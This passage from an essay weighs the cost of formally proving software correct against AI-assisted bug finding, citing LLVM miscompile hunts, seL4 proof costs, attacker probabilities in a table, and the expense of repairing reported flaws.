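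For the online shop, a proof could conceivably prevent 10 to 18 failures costing $50,000 each over several years, but releasing changes gradually and reversing them quickly provides much of the same benefit for less money. The photo app's developer would still pay for a proof that mainly benefits users, so cheaper proof reduces this externality but doesn't remove it.

Shared libraries gain the most, because one proof serves every program that uses the library. They also tend to be small and to have published standards.

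### AI also makes bugs cheaper to find

Holzmann asked what proof adds to cheaper methods, and those methods are improving too. In January 2026 Justin Lebar, an engineer who has worked on compilers for a decade, wrote a tool with an AI's help to test LLVM, a widely used compiler, and found five bugs in a few weeks. In May, agents that simply read the code found hundreds of plausible bugs in an afternoon for slightly more than $10,000, according to *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026).

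Lebar examined about 30 of the bugs, and at least one was very serious: it could silently corrupt data. If there were 300 bugs in total and one in 30 was serious, each serious bug cost about $1,000 to find. A few days later, Lebar estimated that newer tools had cut the cost per important bug to perhaps a fifth, with a very large margin of error. By contrast, repeating the seL4 proof would cost $19,000 to $190,000 for each bug that ordinary development would have left in the released software.

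Bug-finding is therefore far cheaper per bug, and a developer who does it first leaves fewer bugs for a proof to catch. But it cannot show that no bugs remain. The rate at which Lebar's agents found bugs had not fallen when Lebar stopped them. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that verifying parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked on a high-effort setting. The company picked its own examples, so they show only that a proof can find bugs that a model has missed.

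Bug-finding also helps with code that a proof does not cover. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs. The proof left out the supporting code that Lean adds to every program, and the test found a memory error there.

### Attackers can use the same tools

Attackers can also use AI to search for bugs, which raises the expected loss from each bug that remains. Suppose a program has ten exploitable bugs, a proof would remove all of them, and a break-in would cost $5 million. The table gives the chance of a break-in and, in brackets, the most the proof would be worth.

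| Bugs left before the proof | Attackers find each with 2% probability | Attackers find each with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% ($0.9 million) | 99.9% ($5 million) |
| 2, after the owner's AI has found eight | 4% ($0.2 million) | 75% ($3.75 million) |

If the proof costs $880,000, it barely pays for itself in the top left cell. It no longer pays for itself once the owner has used AI to find eight of the bugs, but it pays for itself several times over if attackers have equally good tools.

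The 50 percent is probably too high for the last two bugs, because attackers who use the same models as the owner will tend to find the same bugs, which the owner has already fixed. In this example the proof is worth its cost only if attackers have more than about a 9 percent chance of finding each bug that the owner's tools missed. That could easily happen if attackers have a better model a year later, or if the owner never searched.

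Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. Finding these bugs also helps defenders, but only if someone fixes them.

Repair is much slower than discovery. Lebar's agents found a plausible bug in one part of LLVM about every four minutes, but Wagner's average for a repair after release is 27 staff-hours. At that rate, fixing 1,000 flaws would take 27,000 hours, or about 13.5 person-years, and cost about $3.4 million. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Claude finds in open-source software and reports privately to the volunteers and companies who maintain it. The Atlantic Council notes that seven technology companies gave $12.5 million in March 2026 to help maintainers deal with the large number of reports.

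At the same rate, one repair costs about $3,400, more than Philipp's three modules combined. If a small library has many reported memory errors, having an agent rewrite it and prove it free of memory errors could be cheaper than fixing the reported ones one at a time. The new version would still need testing against the old one, and every program that uses the library would have to switch to it.
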